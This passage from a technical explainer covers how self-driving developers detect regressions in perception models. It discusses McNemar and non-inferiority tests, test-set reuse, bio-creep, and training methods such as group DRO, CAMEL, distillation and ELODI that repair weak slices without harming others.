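Waymo also keeps finding new cases with a model it calls the Critic, which searches driving records for poor driving and helps build test sets. Waymo tests the resulting fixes in simulation before release. According to Waymo, the Critic, the simulator and the model that drives the car all derive from the same foundation model. That is efficient, but they might share blind spots, so people and independent software should review some of the records too.

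### What Tesla has described

Tesla has said more about collecting data than about deciding on releases. The newsletter Dynamically Typed summarised a 2021 talk by Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI. According to the summary, Tesla ran new models silently in customers' cars, turned wrong predictions into new tests, added similar examples to the training set, and retrained. It went through this loop seven times for one release. Using the failures as tests and similar examples for training is the right approach. In NVIDIA's less reassuring account of the talk, engineers built a training set from the mistakes and ran the network through it until it made none, which would not show how the network performs on new cases.

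Touretzky's *notes from Tesla's AI Day* (2022) describe a later example involving a car parked at a junction. The software was going to yield to the stationary car, but the human driver saw that it was empty and drove past. 42how's *Robots, Self-Driving Technology and Supercomputing Centers* (2022) reports that Tesla collected 14,000 similar videos and added them to its training data. A targeted repair like this can damage other slices, for instance by making the software too likely to treat a waiting car as parked.

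Tesla's more recent *Article 39* page, which supports its application to offer supervised self-driving in Europe, reports more than 230,000 tests on fixed routes in six cities, with results broken down by weather and time of day. The system passed 99.7% of tests at crosswalks and 98.9% of 6,974 tests at roundabouts, with no safety-critical events. Repeating fixed routes is a good basis for comparing versions, but one version's pass rate can't show whether the previous version did better. Tesla's much larger studies of customers' cars don't separate results by weather or lighting, so they could miss a regression at night.

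### The withdrawal of FSD Beta 10.3

In October 2021, Tesla withdrew version 10.3 of the Full Self-Driving beta, its early-access driver-assistance software, within a day of releasing it. Tesla explained what happened in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), a filing with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator.

Tesla sent out the update late on Saturday, October 23. By the next morning, customers were reporting false collision warnings and sudden automatic braking. Within hours, Tesla cancelled the update on cars that hadn't installed it, and on the rest it switched off the two features or restored earlier software. Engineers reproduced the fault and found its cause that evening, and Tesla released a corrected version on Monday. The recall covered 11,728 vehicles. Tesla had received 39 reports that might relate to the fault, and knew of no crashes or injuries.

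The filing attributes the fault to a break in communication between two computer chips in the car, not to retraining. The break could occur when the car woke from a standby mode in which one chip was asleep. The neural networks that process video on that chip then ran less consistently and sometimes reported negative speeds for objects when other vehicles were nearby, which could set off the warnings and the brakes.

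A suite that runs a network on stored images would probably have missed this, since the network's weights did not cause it. To catch it, developers would have to test the complete software on the car's computer, including after it wakes from standby.

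## How can a real regression be told from chance?

Tesla's customers noticed the fault in version 10.3 within a day. Most regressions are harder to spot. They may appear only as a lower score on one slice of a test set, and a score can fall by chance even if the new version is as good as the old one.

### Testing two versions on the same cases

Both versions are scored on the same 400 wheelchair users in the invented test set. Someone half hidden in shadow is hard for either version to detect, so a test set with many such people lowers both recall figures. A statistical test that treats the two figures as independent therefore usually overstates how much their difference could vary by chance.

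McNemar's test, which the statistician Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947, uses only the cases on which the two versions disagree. In the wheelchair slice, the new version lost 40 people and gained 12. If the versions were equally good, each of these 52 people would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, so about 26 losses would be typical. The test measures how far the result is from an even split:

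(L − G)² / (L + G) = (40 − 12)² / 52 = 15.1

When the versions are equally good, this figure exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. An exact calculation gives equally clear evidence, because 52 tosses of a fair coin give 40 or more heads only about 6 times in 100,000.

Pairing changes the conclusion for the dry-day slice, where the new version missed 120 people the old one had detected and detected 160 the old one had missed. McNemar's statistic is 5.7, which is good evidence of an improvement. In an unpaired test, the half-point gain would be only 1.7 standard errors (a standard error is the typical size of chance variation in a result), below the usual threshold of 1.96.

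*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) applied a one-sided version of McNemar's test to language models compressed to cut running costs. One kind of compression lowered a Llama model's accuracy by 0.79 points over about 25,000 questions, far more than chance would easily explain. It flipped 9.0% of the answers, while another kind flipped 8.7% but left accuracy almost unchanged. Running the original model again flipped 1.3%. A high flip rate is therefore evidence of a regression only if newly wrong answers clearly outnumber newly right ones.

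McNemar's test assumes that the cases are independent. Suppose the 40 losses came from four people filmed for ten frames each, and the 12 gains came from one person filmed for 12 frames. The fair comparison would be four losses against one gain, and chance alone would produce at least four losses among five people 19% of the time.

### One pair of models, or the training recipe?

A significant result shows that one set of weights is worse than another, but not that retraining on the same data would produce the same regression. Sunaryono (2026) points out in *BRIDGE* that McNemar's test compares two existing models, while comparing training procedures requires training with each several times.

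Suppose the developers train five detectors with the old recipe and five with the new one, then test all ten on the 400 wheelchair users. The old recipe gives recall of 85%, 81%, 83%, 86% and 80%. The new one gives 78%, 82%, 80%, 84% and 81%. The averages are 83% and 81%, and the two-point difference has a standard error of 1.5 points, so the new recipe may be no worse. The original comparison happened to pair an old detector that was above average for its recipe with a new one that was below average for its own.

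The developers still shouldn't release the unlucky version, but they might train again with the same recipe before redesigning it. They would need about 23 runs of each recipe to settle whether the two really differ by two points, and few companies could afford that for a large perception model.

### No loss found, or a large loss ruled out?

Finding no significant loss does not show that any loss is small, because with few test cases even a large loss may not be significant. A non-inferiority test starts by assuming that the loss is at least as large as a chosen margin, and the new version passes only if the results make that assumption implausible.

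Zhang and colleagues compared three release rules in simulations of an update that lost 2.2 points on one slice, just beyond a two-point margin. Each slice had 512 cases. In the table, D is the measured change, m is the margin, SE is the standard error, and z is 1.645 for a one-sided error rate of 5%.

| Rule | Release if | Harmful update released, 1 slice | Harmful update released, 32 slices |
|---|---|---|---|
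| Measured loss within margin | D ≥ −m | 41.2% | 40.9% |
| No significant harm | D + z × SE ≥ −m | 92.7% | 99.7% |
| Non-inferiority | D − z × SE ≥ −m | 2.9% | 2.6% |

The same rules that can release an update whose loss exceeds the margin by only 0.2 points can also release updates with much larger losses. Zhang and colleagues calculate that with a true loss of 20 points, a margin of five and a standard error of ten, the no-significant-harm rule would release the update 56% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% for the non-inferiority rule. Looking only for significant harm also gives developers a reason to test less, since a smaller test set makes harm harder to detect.

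Whether candidate B from the previous section passes depends on the rule. It detected three fewer of the 600 people in rain, a measured loss of half a point, which is well within the two-point margin. But if it lost 28 detections and gained 25, the standard error is 1.2 points and the true loss could plausibly be as large as 2.5 points, so it would fail a non-inferiority test.

### How many cases does a non-inferiority test need?

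If two versions are equally good, the standard error of the difference between them is √(f/N), as Kübler and colleagues show, where f is the share of cases that flip and N is the number of cases. To pass, the new version needs a measured change above −m + 1.645 × SE. When the true change is zero, the measured change is above −0.84 × SE in 80% of samples. The new version therefore has an 80% chance of passing when

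m = (1.645 + 0.84) × SE

Putting in the formula for the standard error, with 13% of cases flipping and a two-point margin, gives

N = (1.645 + 0.84)² × f / m² = 6.18 × 0.13 / 0.02² ≈ 2,000

The wheelchair slice has only 400 cases, so a new version as good as the old one would pass about 30% of the time. The margin would have to be 4.5 points for such a version to have an 80% chance of passing.

A one-point margin would require about 8,000 cases. A two-point margin would require the same number if the new version were truly one point worse, because only one point of the margin would remain. If one pedestrian in 250 uses a wheelchair, a random sample would need about 500,000 pedestrians to include 2,000 wheelchair users.

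The formula is an approximation that works well for large samples. Zhang and colleagues also give a more cautious formula that holds for any distribution of scores between 0 and 1, and it requires about 45,000 cases here. They applied a similarly cautious test to models that classify handwritten digits, with about 36 test images per class and a three-point margin. No update passed, even when further training had raised average accuracy.

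Developers who can't collect enough cases can accept a wider margin or keep the old version, along with its weakness at night.

### Testing many slices

Suppose a suite has 200 slices and retraining has not changed the model's true performance on any of them. If developers test each slice for a regression at the 5% significance level, they should expect about ten false alarms.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level among the slices, so a loss in any one slice must be significant at 0.025%. The loss among wheelchair users is significant even at that level, but the corrected test misses many smaller losses. In a slice of 400 cases where 13% flip, an uncorrected test would detect a true loss of five points about 87% of the time, and a corrected test only 24%.

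The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is usually less strict than Bonferroni. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the slices it flags, so it detects more losses when many slices have regressed. When only one slice has regressed, it is about as strict as Bonferroni.

Pooling all the slices into one test avoids the correction but, like an average, can hide a drop on one slice. The invented update would show a net gain, for example, because it gained 317 people overall and lost 205. Kübler and colleagues therefore also compare the largest drop on any one task, measured in standard errors, with the largest drop that chance would produce across all the tasks.

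Developers can also retest the flagged slices on fresh cases. A second test at the 5% level would reduce false alarms from ten per release to one every two releases, on average, and a real five-point loss would show up in both tests about 76% of the time. They would need fresh cases only for the flagged slices.

Non-inferiority tests need no correction for the number of slices if the release gate requires every slice to pass. Zhang and colleagues prove this by noting that an unacceptable update has a loss beyond the margin on at least one slice, and that slice passes by mistake at most 5% of the time, however many others are tested. Correcting the no-significant-harm rule makes it easier to pass, which is why the table shows it releasing more harmful updates with 32 slices than with one.

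If every slice must pass, good updates will often fail. For an equally good version to have an 80% chance of passing on 200 independent slices, each slice would need about 7,200 cases instead of 2,000. It makes sense to reserve non-inferiority tests for the few slices where a miss is most dangerous, and to test the rest for a loss to decide which ones to investigate.

### How reuse wears out a test set

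All these calculations assume that the test cases did not influence which version the developers chose. But developers who adjust each version after seeing the last one's test results tend to keep changes that helped on those cases only by chance. The scores then rise faster than real performance, and may rise even when real performance is falling.

Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 candidates that were all slightly beyond the margin. Releasing any candidate that passed a 5% test led to a harmful release 97.5% of the time. Dividing the 5% among the candidates reduced this to 3%. Real candidates from one team would resemble each other more than the simulated ones did, so the risk would probably be lower.

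Working with real data, Sunaryono used the same data to choose updates to small prediction models and to judge them. Depending on the collection of datasets, between 12.5% and 25.6% of the updates that appeared to help were no better than the old model, or worse. Among updates with an apparent gain of half a point or less, the share was 38% to 64%. Choosing updates on one part of the data, judging them on another, and requiring a clear gain cut the overall share to below 2%.

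Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated a developer who started with the best possible model, so every change made it worse. The developer tested 50 changes on the same 100 cases and built on those that passed. When the test was not corrected for this reuse, the developer approved at least one harmful change 75% of the time. The model's ability to rank cases appeared to have improved by at least 0.02, on a scale where 1 is perfect, but it had fallen by 0.025 on average.

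A Bonferroni correction prevented this. In a second simulation, where most changes were improvements, it approved an average of only two out of up to 15 changes. Methods that reuse the error allowance from earlier approvals, or account for the similarity between successive models, approved about five.

### ease.ml/ci

Many software teams use continuous integration, which automatically tests every change to the shared code. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) adapts this practice to models. Users write a condition, for example that the new model must be at least two points more accurate than the old one and change no more than 10% of its predictions. They also choose an error tolerance ε, an acceptable probability δ of a wrong verdict, and the number of versions H to test. ease.ml/ci then calculates how many test cases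 they must supply.

To measure one model's accuracy once, the basic formula is

N = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

A tolerance of one point and a 0.01% chance of error (δ) require about 46,000 cases. If the developers never see the results, testing H versions requires replacing δ with δ/H. If they see whether each version passed, they can adapt the next one, and H tests can produce 2ᴴ different sequences of results. The system then uses δ/2ᴴ to cover them all. The number of cases depends on the logarithm of δ, so it remains manageable at loose tolerances even with this correction. The table gives the number of cases required for 32 versions at the same δ.

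| Quantity measured | Tolerance | Results hidden from developers | Results shown to developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of new model | 5 points | 2,536 | 6,279 |
| Accuracy of new model | 1 point | 63,381 | 156,956 |
| Change in accuracy from old model | 5 points | 10,696 | 25,668 |
| Change in accuracy from old model | 1 point | 267,385 | 641,684 |

A compromise is to show developers the results but replace the test set as soon as a version passes. Until then they see only failures, which give them little to adapt to, so the test set needs no more cases than if the results were hidden. When a test set reaches its limit, the system signals that a new one is needed, and the developers can use the old one for development.

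Some results are too close to the threshold to judge, and users decide beforehand whether to count them as passes or failures. To guard against regressions, such results should count as failures, as they would in a non-inferiority test.

Renggli and colleagues also found that testing needs much less labeled data when two versions rarely disagree. If no more than 10% of predictions change, a test with a one-point tolerance requires 29,000 cases with results hidden and 67,000 with results shown. People need to label only the cases where the versions disagree, or about 2,200 for each new version. Labeling that many is practical for overall accuracy, but 2,200 cases is more than five times the size of the whole wheelchair slice, and each slice would need its own test set.

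*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) developed this idea into a test that stays valid even if developers check continuously and stop as soon as the results are clear. With a one-point tolerance, 56% of the acceptable updates passed without any labels, because accuracy can't fall by more than the share of predictions that change. When the old and new versions disagreed too often for that, the test typically needed 327 labels, compared with 2,906 for labelling cases at random. Most of these updates changed only the last layer of a classifier, so the two versions rarely disagreed.

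Retraining to fix a weakness is harder to approve without labels. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) notes that a useful update is supposed to change decisions, and proposes that developers declare in advance where it should change them. They can then check without labels that little has changed elsewhere. The invented night repair would fail this check if the limit on changed outcomes were two percentage points, because it changed the outcome for 3.5% of pedestrians on dry days and 8.3% in rain.

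### Bio-creep

Performance can decline even if developers use a large, fresh test set for every release. Suppose the margin is two points and each of ten updates lowers true recall on wheelchair users by one point. Each update correctly passes because its loss is within the margin, but after all ten, recall has fallen from 85% to 75%. Drug researchers call this bio-creep. It can happen when each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the previous one.

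*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated several ways of approving updates to a diagnostic model, with a five-point margin. In one simulation, each proposed update was 2.5 points worse on either sensitivity (recall) or specificity (the share of healthy people the model correctly clears), and 1.25 points better on the other. In another, the proposals improved for a while and then alternately got worse and better. The table shows the final sensitivity.

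| Each update must be non-inferior to | Steady decline | Rise and fall |
|---|---|---|
| The last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| The original version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Every earlier approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| No updates allowed | 78.8% | 69.7% |

Comparing each update only with the last approved version allowed bio-creep. Comparing every update with the original version prevented it in the first simulation but worked badly in the second, where the original was so weak that later versions could lose much of what their predecessors had gained and still pass.

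Requiring each update to match every earlier approved version worked well in both. This policy also used stricter tests to limit the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window of time. But it slowed progress. When every proposal was a large improvement, sensitivity averaged 75.3% over the whole period, compared with 77.1% under the policy of testing updates only against the last approved version, although both ended at about 80%.

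Comparing a model with older versions also makes gradual losses easier to detect. With 400 wheelchair users and 13% of cases flipping, the standard error is 1.8 points, so a one-point loss can't be told from chance. A loss that had built up to ten points since the reference version would stand out, even if many more cases had flipped.

Balachandran proposes dividing a fixed error allowance among all future updates, with each getting less than the one before. This limits the chance of ever approving an update whose loss exceeds the margin. But it would not stop the ten one-point losses, because each is within the margin. Zhang and colleagues suggest a limit on cumulative loss, which would stop them. If wheelchair users could lose no more than two points in total, the third update would exceed the limit.

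These defences work best when driving conditions are stable. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that earlier methods for controlling bio-creep guarantee their error rates only if the data distribution stays the same. When Feng and colleagues simulated conditions in which the better of two versions kept changing, the policy of matching every earlier version ended with a sensitivity of 63%, while the original model would have scored 77%.

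Developers should keep the reference versions of the model runnable and evaluate them on each new test set, instead of relying on their scores from older test sets.

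## Which training methods repair a slice and protect the rest?

A release gate can keep a version with regressions off the road, but the developers are then left with the old version and its weakness at night. They may have to train differently to get a version that passes. Some methods focus training more on weak slices or remove the shortcuts behind the errors, while others keep the new version close to the old one. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, not detectors.

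### Training on the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a rare slice counts for little. Group DRO instead minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise max(L₁, L₂, …, Lₘ)

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) did this with group multipliers that change during training. At each step, the algorithm takes an image from one group and raises that group's multiplier, by more when the loss is higher. It then rescales all the multipliers to sum to one and scales the update to the network's weights by that group's multiplier. Developers need a group label for every training image, but not to run the finished network.

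In the earlier toy model, with a day loss of x² and a night loss of (1 − x)², group DRO settles at x = 0.5 regardless of the share of night images. It lets the day loss rise until the two losses are equal.

Group DRO therefore protects a slice only when its loss is the highest. If loss tracked recall exactly, raising night recall from 80% to 82% would count as progress even if recall for wheelchair users fell from 85% to 81%, because the lowest recall would still rise from 80% to 81%.

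Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on Waterbirds, a dataset they made by pasting photos of birds onto land or water backgrounds. Most of the training images show waterbirds on water or landbirds on land, and only 56 of the 4,795 show a waterbird on land. With the usual settings, a ResNet-50 learned to classify every training image correctly, which left group DRO with little to correct. Accuracy on new images from the worst group was 77% with group DRO and 60% with ordinary training. On CelebA, where the network recognised blond hair in photos of celebrities, worst-group accuracy was 41% with either method.

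Group DRO worked much better once the researchers stopped the network from fitting the training images perfectly. They made the usual penalty on large weights 1,000 to 10,000 times stronger, and worst-group accuracy rose to 84.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA. Average accuracy was 96.6% and 93.5%, within 1.3 points of ordinary training with the usual settings. Without group DRO, the same penalty reduced worst-group accuracy to 21.3% and 37.8%, because a network that can't fit every image gets the lowest average loss by fitting the common kinds.

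A network can also fit 56 images well and still do badly on new ones, so small groups need a lower training loss than large ones. Sagawa and colleagues allowed for this by adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of training images in the group and C is a constant that developers choose. On Waterbirds, the added term is about eight times as large for the smallest group as for the largest. It raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, but average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. Doubling C further improved results on the small groups but worsened them on the large ones.

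A simpler method is to show the network examples from every group equally often. After the researchers tuned each method, this gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on Waterbirds, close to group DRO's 91.4%. But on a text task it gave 64.8%, below ordinary training (66.4%) and far below group DRO (77.7%). Some groups are harder to learn than others, so their losses differ even when the network sees them equally often.

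### Translating images from one slice to another

Group DRO reweights the images that developers already have. CAMEL, a method introduced in *Model Patching* (Goel, Gu and colleagues, 2020), also generates new ones.

The first stage trains an image translator called a CycleGAN for each pair of slices within a class. For example, one translator turns landbirds on land into landbirds on water, without needing matched pairs of photographs. The second stage trains the classifier with

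loss = worst-slice loss in each class, averaged over classes + λ × inconsistency

The inconsistency term measures how much the classifier's predictions differ between versions of the same image. If only the background behind a bird changes, the prediction should stay the same. Like group DRO, CAMEL needs slice labels for the training images.

Goel and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 three times with each method. The table shows average accuracy on each slice of Waterbirds.

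| Slice | Training images | Ordinary training | Group DRO | CAMEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 98.9% | 94.5% | 90.8% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 75.1% | 83.8% | 90.4% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 72.7% | 88.2% | 89.7% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 95.0% | 92.4% | 89.6% |

Both methods repaired the two rare slices and damaged the two common ones. CAMEL produced larger gains and larger losses, and its error rate for landbirds on land rose from 1.1% to 9.2%. Some of that loss is hard to avoid, because a network that ignores the background can't use it as a clue when it matches the bird.

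Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how common each slice is in use. On the test set, which has many more birds on mismatched backgrounds than the training set, CAMEL raised overall accuracy from 86.3% to 90.9%. With the training set's mix of slices, overall accuracy would have fallen from 96.8% to 90.5%. The pattern was similar on a version of CelebA, where accuracy rose from 60% to 84% on blond men but fell from 98% to 91% on blond women.

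Strengthening the consistency term helped only with the translated images. When Goel and colleagues increased λ from 20 to 200, worst-slice accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 82% to 89% with the translations, but fell from 88% to 79% with standard augmentation, such as rotations and colour changes. A large λ forces the classifier to ignore whatever the edits change, and standard edits can change features that distinguish the classes.

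CAMEL also helped with a real problem in skin-cancer images, where coloured bandages appear on about half of the benign lesions and none of the malignant ones. It raised accuracy on malignant lesions from 66% to 79%, but didn't change how well the network ranked malignant lesions above benign ones across all thresholds (92.5 out of 100 before and after). Part of the accuracy gain may therefore have come from calling more lesions malignant, which developers could also do by moving the threshold.

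This method suits translating day into night in a driving dataset, since that changes the lighting and leaves the people in place. Turning a walking pedestrian into a wheelchair user would be much harder, because the translator would have to change the person's shape and would have few wheelchair users to learn from.

### Removing several shortcuts at once

Li and colleagues found, with cars, backgrounds and nearby objects, that suppressing one shortcut can increase the errors that another causes. They designed the Last Layer Ensemble to suppress several shortcuts together. To use it, developers need to know which shortcuts are present and have a way to edit each one, but they don't need to label the shortcuts in each image.

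The network has one shared body and several final layers. One final layer trains on the original images, and each of the others trains on images with one kind of edit, such as a swapped background. A separate small classifier learns to recognise which kind of edit an image resembles, and for a new image it sets the weight of each final layer's prediction. The researchers also prevented this classifier from influencing the shared body, which might otherwise have come to rely more on the shortcuts.

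On UrbanCars, misleading backgrounds lowered accuracy by 2.1 points, misleading objects by 2.7 and both together by 5.9. After standard training, both together had lowered it by 69.2 points. Accuracy on the familiar mix of images was 96.7%, 0.9 points lower than with standard training, whereas group DRO with both sets of labels had lowered it by six points.

The method also worked on ImageNet, with edits to watermarks, texture and backgrounds. Adding a watermark to the test images lowered accuracy by 25.4 points for a standard ResNet-50 but by only 6.2 points for the Last Layer Ensemble, which also depended less on texture and backgrounds. Its accuracy on ordinary images was almost unchanged, at 76.3% compared with 76.4% for the ResNet-50.

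Separate final layers helped because the edits can interfere with one another. For example, repainting an image to disguise its texture can make a watermark stand out more. When Li and colleagues trained a single final layer on all the edited images, it relied more on backgrounds and watermarks than the full ensemble did. When they kept the separate layers but averaged their outputs with equal weights, adding the watermark lowered accuracy by 17.8 points.

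### When nobody has labelled the groups

Driving datasets often lack the group labels that group DRO and CAMEL require. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens without them. Its benchmark, SubpopBench, compares 20 methods on 12 datasets of photographs, X-rays and text, using more than 10,000 trained models. In the hardest setting, developers had no group labels for training or for choosing between models. Methods designed for groups used classes instead, so group DRO gave more weight to the class with the highest loss.

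Worst-group accuracy averaged 59.9% with ordinary training and 64.5% with group DRO. One chest X-ray dataset accounted for 60% of that gain, and group DRO did worse than ordinary training on five of the 12 datasets. On Waterbirds, group DRO reached 73.1%, far below the 91.4% that Sagawa and colleagues achieved with labels. The best methods overall, which learn features through ordinary training and then retrain the final layer on more balanced data, averaged about 66%.

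The benefit of rebalancing the final layer depended on why the network was weak. Rebalancing raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points on datasets where a shortcut was the main problem, and by 11.9 where one class was rare. It did not help where the rare examples were an unusual kind within a class, and did slight harm where the training set had none of them. Wheelchair users are an unusual kind of pedestrian, so these results suggest that collecting more images of them would help more than reweighting the few already in the dataset.

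How developers choose between trained models can matter more than the training method. On six of the datasets, picking the model with the best overall accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by an average of 15 points compared with picking with full knowledge of the groups. Picking the model with the best accuracy on its worst class lowered it by only 1.8 points and required no group labels.

Yang and colleagues also found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision. Precision is the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct, so when a pedestrian detector has lower precision, a larger share of its detections are false alarms.

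A newer method, Alavi's PEEL (2026), tries to find the shortcuts automatically. One program proposes edits to the training images, such as replacing the background, and a second rejects edits that seem to have altered the object itself. PEEL then measures how much each kind of edit changes the network's scores, compared with edits known to be irrelevant. A large change is evidence of a shortcut, and the network is retrained on images with that edit.

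PEEL can get its suggestions from the network's mistakes. When it selected from benchmark-specific edits, it beat methods that use group labels on both Waterbirds and UrbanCars. When it also generated the edits, it improved on ordinary training in five of six benchmarks but did worse than with the benchmark-specific edits.

The checking program is a weak point, because it may accept an edit that has damaged the object. For a simple linear model with one remaining shortcut, Alavi's theory gives the share of bad edits that training can tolerate:

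tolerable share = (p − r) / (2p − 1)

Here p is how often the object indicates the right answer, and r is how often the shortcut does. If p is 95% and r is 90%, training can tolerate 5.6% bad edits. Once the edits cover that shortcut too, r is effectively 50%, and training can tolerate 50% bad edits. In a simulation with otherwise perfect data, a single bad edit among 1,000 images reduced worst-group accuracy to zero. This rarely happens with real data, because a few examples that contradict the shortcut prevent it. PEEL also has people check a random sample of the accepted edits.

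### Replaying old images

Methods that focus on weak slices don't stop a network from forgetting an earlier repair. The most direct protection is replay, which mixes images from earlier training into the new training data. It requires the old images and their labels, but not the old model.

In the toy model, the amount of replay determines how much daytime performance is lost and how much night performance improves. Suppose the model starts at x = 0.5, with both losses at 0.25, and trains further on night images with a share r of old daytime images mixed in. Training settles at x = 1 − r. Without replay, the day loss rises to 1. With 20% replay, it rises to 0.64 and the night loss falls to 0.04. With 50% replay, both losses stay at 0.25, so replay prevents forgetting but also prevents any improvement at night. A network with enough spare capacity could lower both losses, and replay would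 then limit the improvement at night little or not at all.

Training on all the tasks shuffled together worked well in Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's digit experiments, but mixing in general data did not stop the robot-control model in *TwinBrainVLA* from forgetting. Developers who can't replay all their old images should prioritize the ones that networks forget most easily, which probably include many of the images of wheelchair users.

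Stored images can also act as a constraint on training. At each step, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's method compares the gradient on the new images, g, with the gradient on the stored ones, m. If the two are more than 90 degrees apart, it removes the harmful part of the step. With one stored set, the corrected gradient is

g − [(g · m) / (m · m)] × m

A small step based on this gradient leaves the loss on the stored images unchanged, to a first approximation. In the toy model, using this gradient would stop the night repair completely, because any change that helps at night hurts by day. But a network with millions of weights can usually improve in other directions.

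### Copying the old version where it was right

Replay trains the new version on the old images' labels. Distillation trains it to reproduce the old version's scores. *Positive-Congruent Training* introduced a variant called focal distillation, which copies the old network more closely on images it classified correctly:

loss = classification loss + Σ (α + β × c) × ½‖new scores − old scores‖²

For each training image, c is 1 if the old network was right and 0 if it was wrong. The scores are the numbers the network computes for each class before converting them to probabilities. The method needs the old network and labelled images, but no group labels.

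The table shows the results for two ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet. The old network's error rate was 30.2%.

| Weight where old network was wrong (α) | Weight where it was right (α + β) | New error rate | Negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30.3% | 6.4% |
| 0 | 1 | 31.5% | 5.3% |
| 1 | 1 | 31.1% | 3.9% |
| 1 | 6 | 30.5% | 2.4% |
| 1 | 21 | 33.6% | 6.9% |

The best setting cut negative flips by almost two-thirds and raised the error rate by 0.2 points. Training the new network to copy the old one only on images the old one got right removed few of the flips, although it left the new network free to correct every mistake. The researchers concluded that the new network has to learn from the old one's behaviour on all images, including those it got wrong.

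Copying the old network's scores also preserves its errors. On an image that the old network got wrong, the classification loss pulls the new network towards the right answer, while the distillation term pulls it towards the old network's scores. This conflict is greater when the old network is weaker. In one test on the iNaturalist dataset, the old network was trained on half the images and had an error rate of 79%. A larger network trained on all the images had an error rate of 36% with ordinary training and 67% with focal distillation. Focal distillation reduced negative flips from 3.8% to 2.0%, a small gain compared with the near doubling of the error rate.

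In the invented night-repair example, the old detector is weakest on night scenes, where the developers most want the new one to behave differently. They could reduce or switch off the distillation term for those scenes and keep it for the rest. They would still have to test each slice, because the published flip rates are for whole test sets.

### Averaging several networks

An ensemble combines several networks by averaging their scores. *Positive-Congruent Training* found that replacing one ensemble of 16 ResNet-18 networks with another gave a negative flip rate of 1.7%, even though neither was trained to match the other.

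Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *ELODI*, explained this by the variation in scores between training runs. If an image's score has a variance of σ² between runs, the average of m networks has a variance of σ²/m. Suppose a pedestrian's score is on average 0.6 above the detection threshold, with a standard deviation of 1. A single detector would miss that person in 27% of training runs. Averaging eight detectors reduces the standard deviation to 0.35 and the chance of a miss to 4.5%, so an old and a new ensemble would seldom disagree.

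Averaging can't remove a regression that the new training data reliably causes. Suppose the night repair lowers the same person's average score to 0.6 below the threshold. A single detector would then miss them in 73% of runs, and an ensemble of eight in more than 95%. Zhao and colleagues saw a similar limit when the old and new networks had different designs. The flip rate fell as the ensembles grew, then levelled off above zero.

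Running eight networks in a car would take a lot of computation, so ELODI transfers the benefit to one. Developers train eight copies of the new network from different random starting weights and average their scores. They then train a single network both to classify correctly, using the usual loss, and to match the average scores on the ten highest-scoring classes. The eight copies are discarded after training.

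The table compares ELODI with focal distillation when a ResNet-50 replaces a ResNet-18. Each cell gives the new network's error rate, then its negative flip rate.

| Update | Ordinary training | Focal distillation | ELODI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, same data | 24.7%, 4.3% | 26.3%, 2.9% | 23.1%, 2.1% |
| ImageNet, twice the images per class | 24.7%, 3.5% | 33.1%, 2.7% | 23.1%, 2.2% |
| iNaturalist, twice the images per class | 36.0%, 3.8% | 66.9%, 2.0% | 34.3%, 1.5% |

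ELODI had the lowest error and flip rates in all three updates because it copies an ensemble of the new network rather than the weaker old network. But its flip rates depend on the old network having been trained with ELODI too. For an old network trained without it, Zhao and colleagues added a term that pulled the new network towards the old one, and the flip rate in the first update was about 2.5%. ELODI also suits repeated releases. Over a chain of three networks, every pair had a flip rate of 2.0% to 2.3%, compared with 3.9% to 4.4% after ordinary training.

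The main drawback is having to train nine networks instead of one. Averaging the copies' weights avoids the final training stage, and *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* reports that weight averaging reduces flips as much as averaging the copies' outputs.

### Using these methods on detectors

The experiments with group DRO, CAMEL, the Last Layer Ensemble, focal distillation and ELODI all used classifiers. A street image can contain people from several slices, so group DRO in a detector would have to weight each labeled person separately. An ensemble of detectors would have to match boxes around the same person before averaging their scores.

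Distillation needs particular care because the old detector's output is "background" wherever it missed a pedestrian, and copying that output would teach the new detector to miss the same person. Developers can avoid this by copying only the boxes that match a labelled pedestrian, but the equivalent setting worked poorly for classifiers. In the closest test on a detector, Wu and colleagues filled in missing labels with boxes from an earlier version. That greatly reduced the forgetting of whole classes, but the benefit for a slice such as wheelchair users could be much smaller.

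In the invented night repair, the developers could sensibly start by adding varied night images and replaying the old training images, including every one that shows a wheelchair user. If recall for wheelchair users still fell in most training runs, they could add distillation on daytime scenes. If recall fell in only some runs, ELODI would be the better choice, and the models from those runs and the others could serve as its ensemble.

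## Can a trained model be patched without full retraining?

Retraining a large detector on all its old and new images is slow, and sometimes the developers no longer have the old images. Patching is meant to fix one weakness with a smaller change to the trained model, while keeping the rest of its behaviour. CAMEL has the same aim, but it trains on the whole dataset. Developers can mix old and new weights, search for a few weights to alter, or solve for the smallest change that corrects the model's outputs on a list of images. They can also leave the old model unchanged and use a different one for certain inputs.

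### Mixing old and new weights

Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights*, introduced a method called PAINT. Developers fine-tune the old model on the task where it is weak, then mix each weight before and after fine-tuning:

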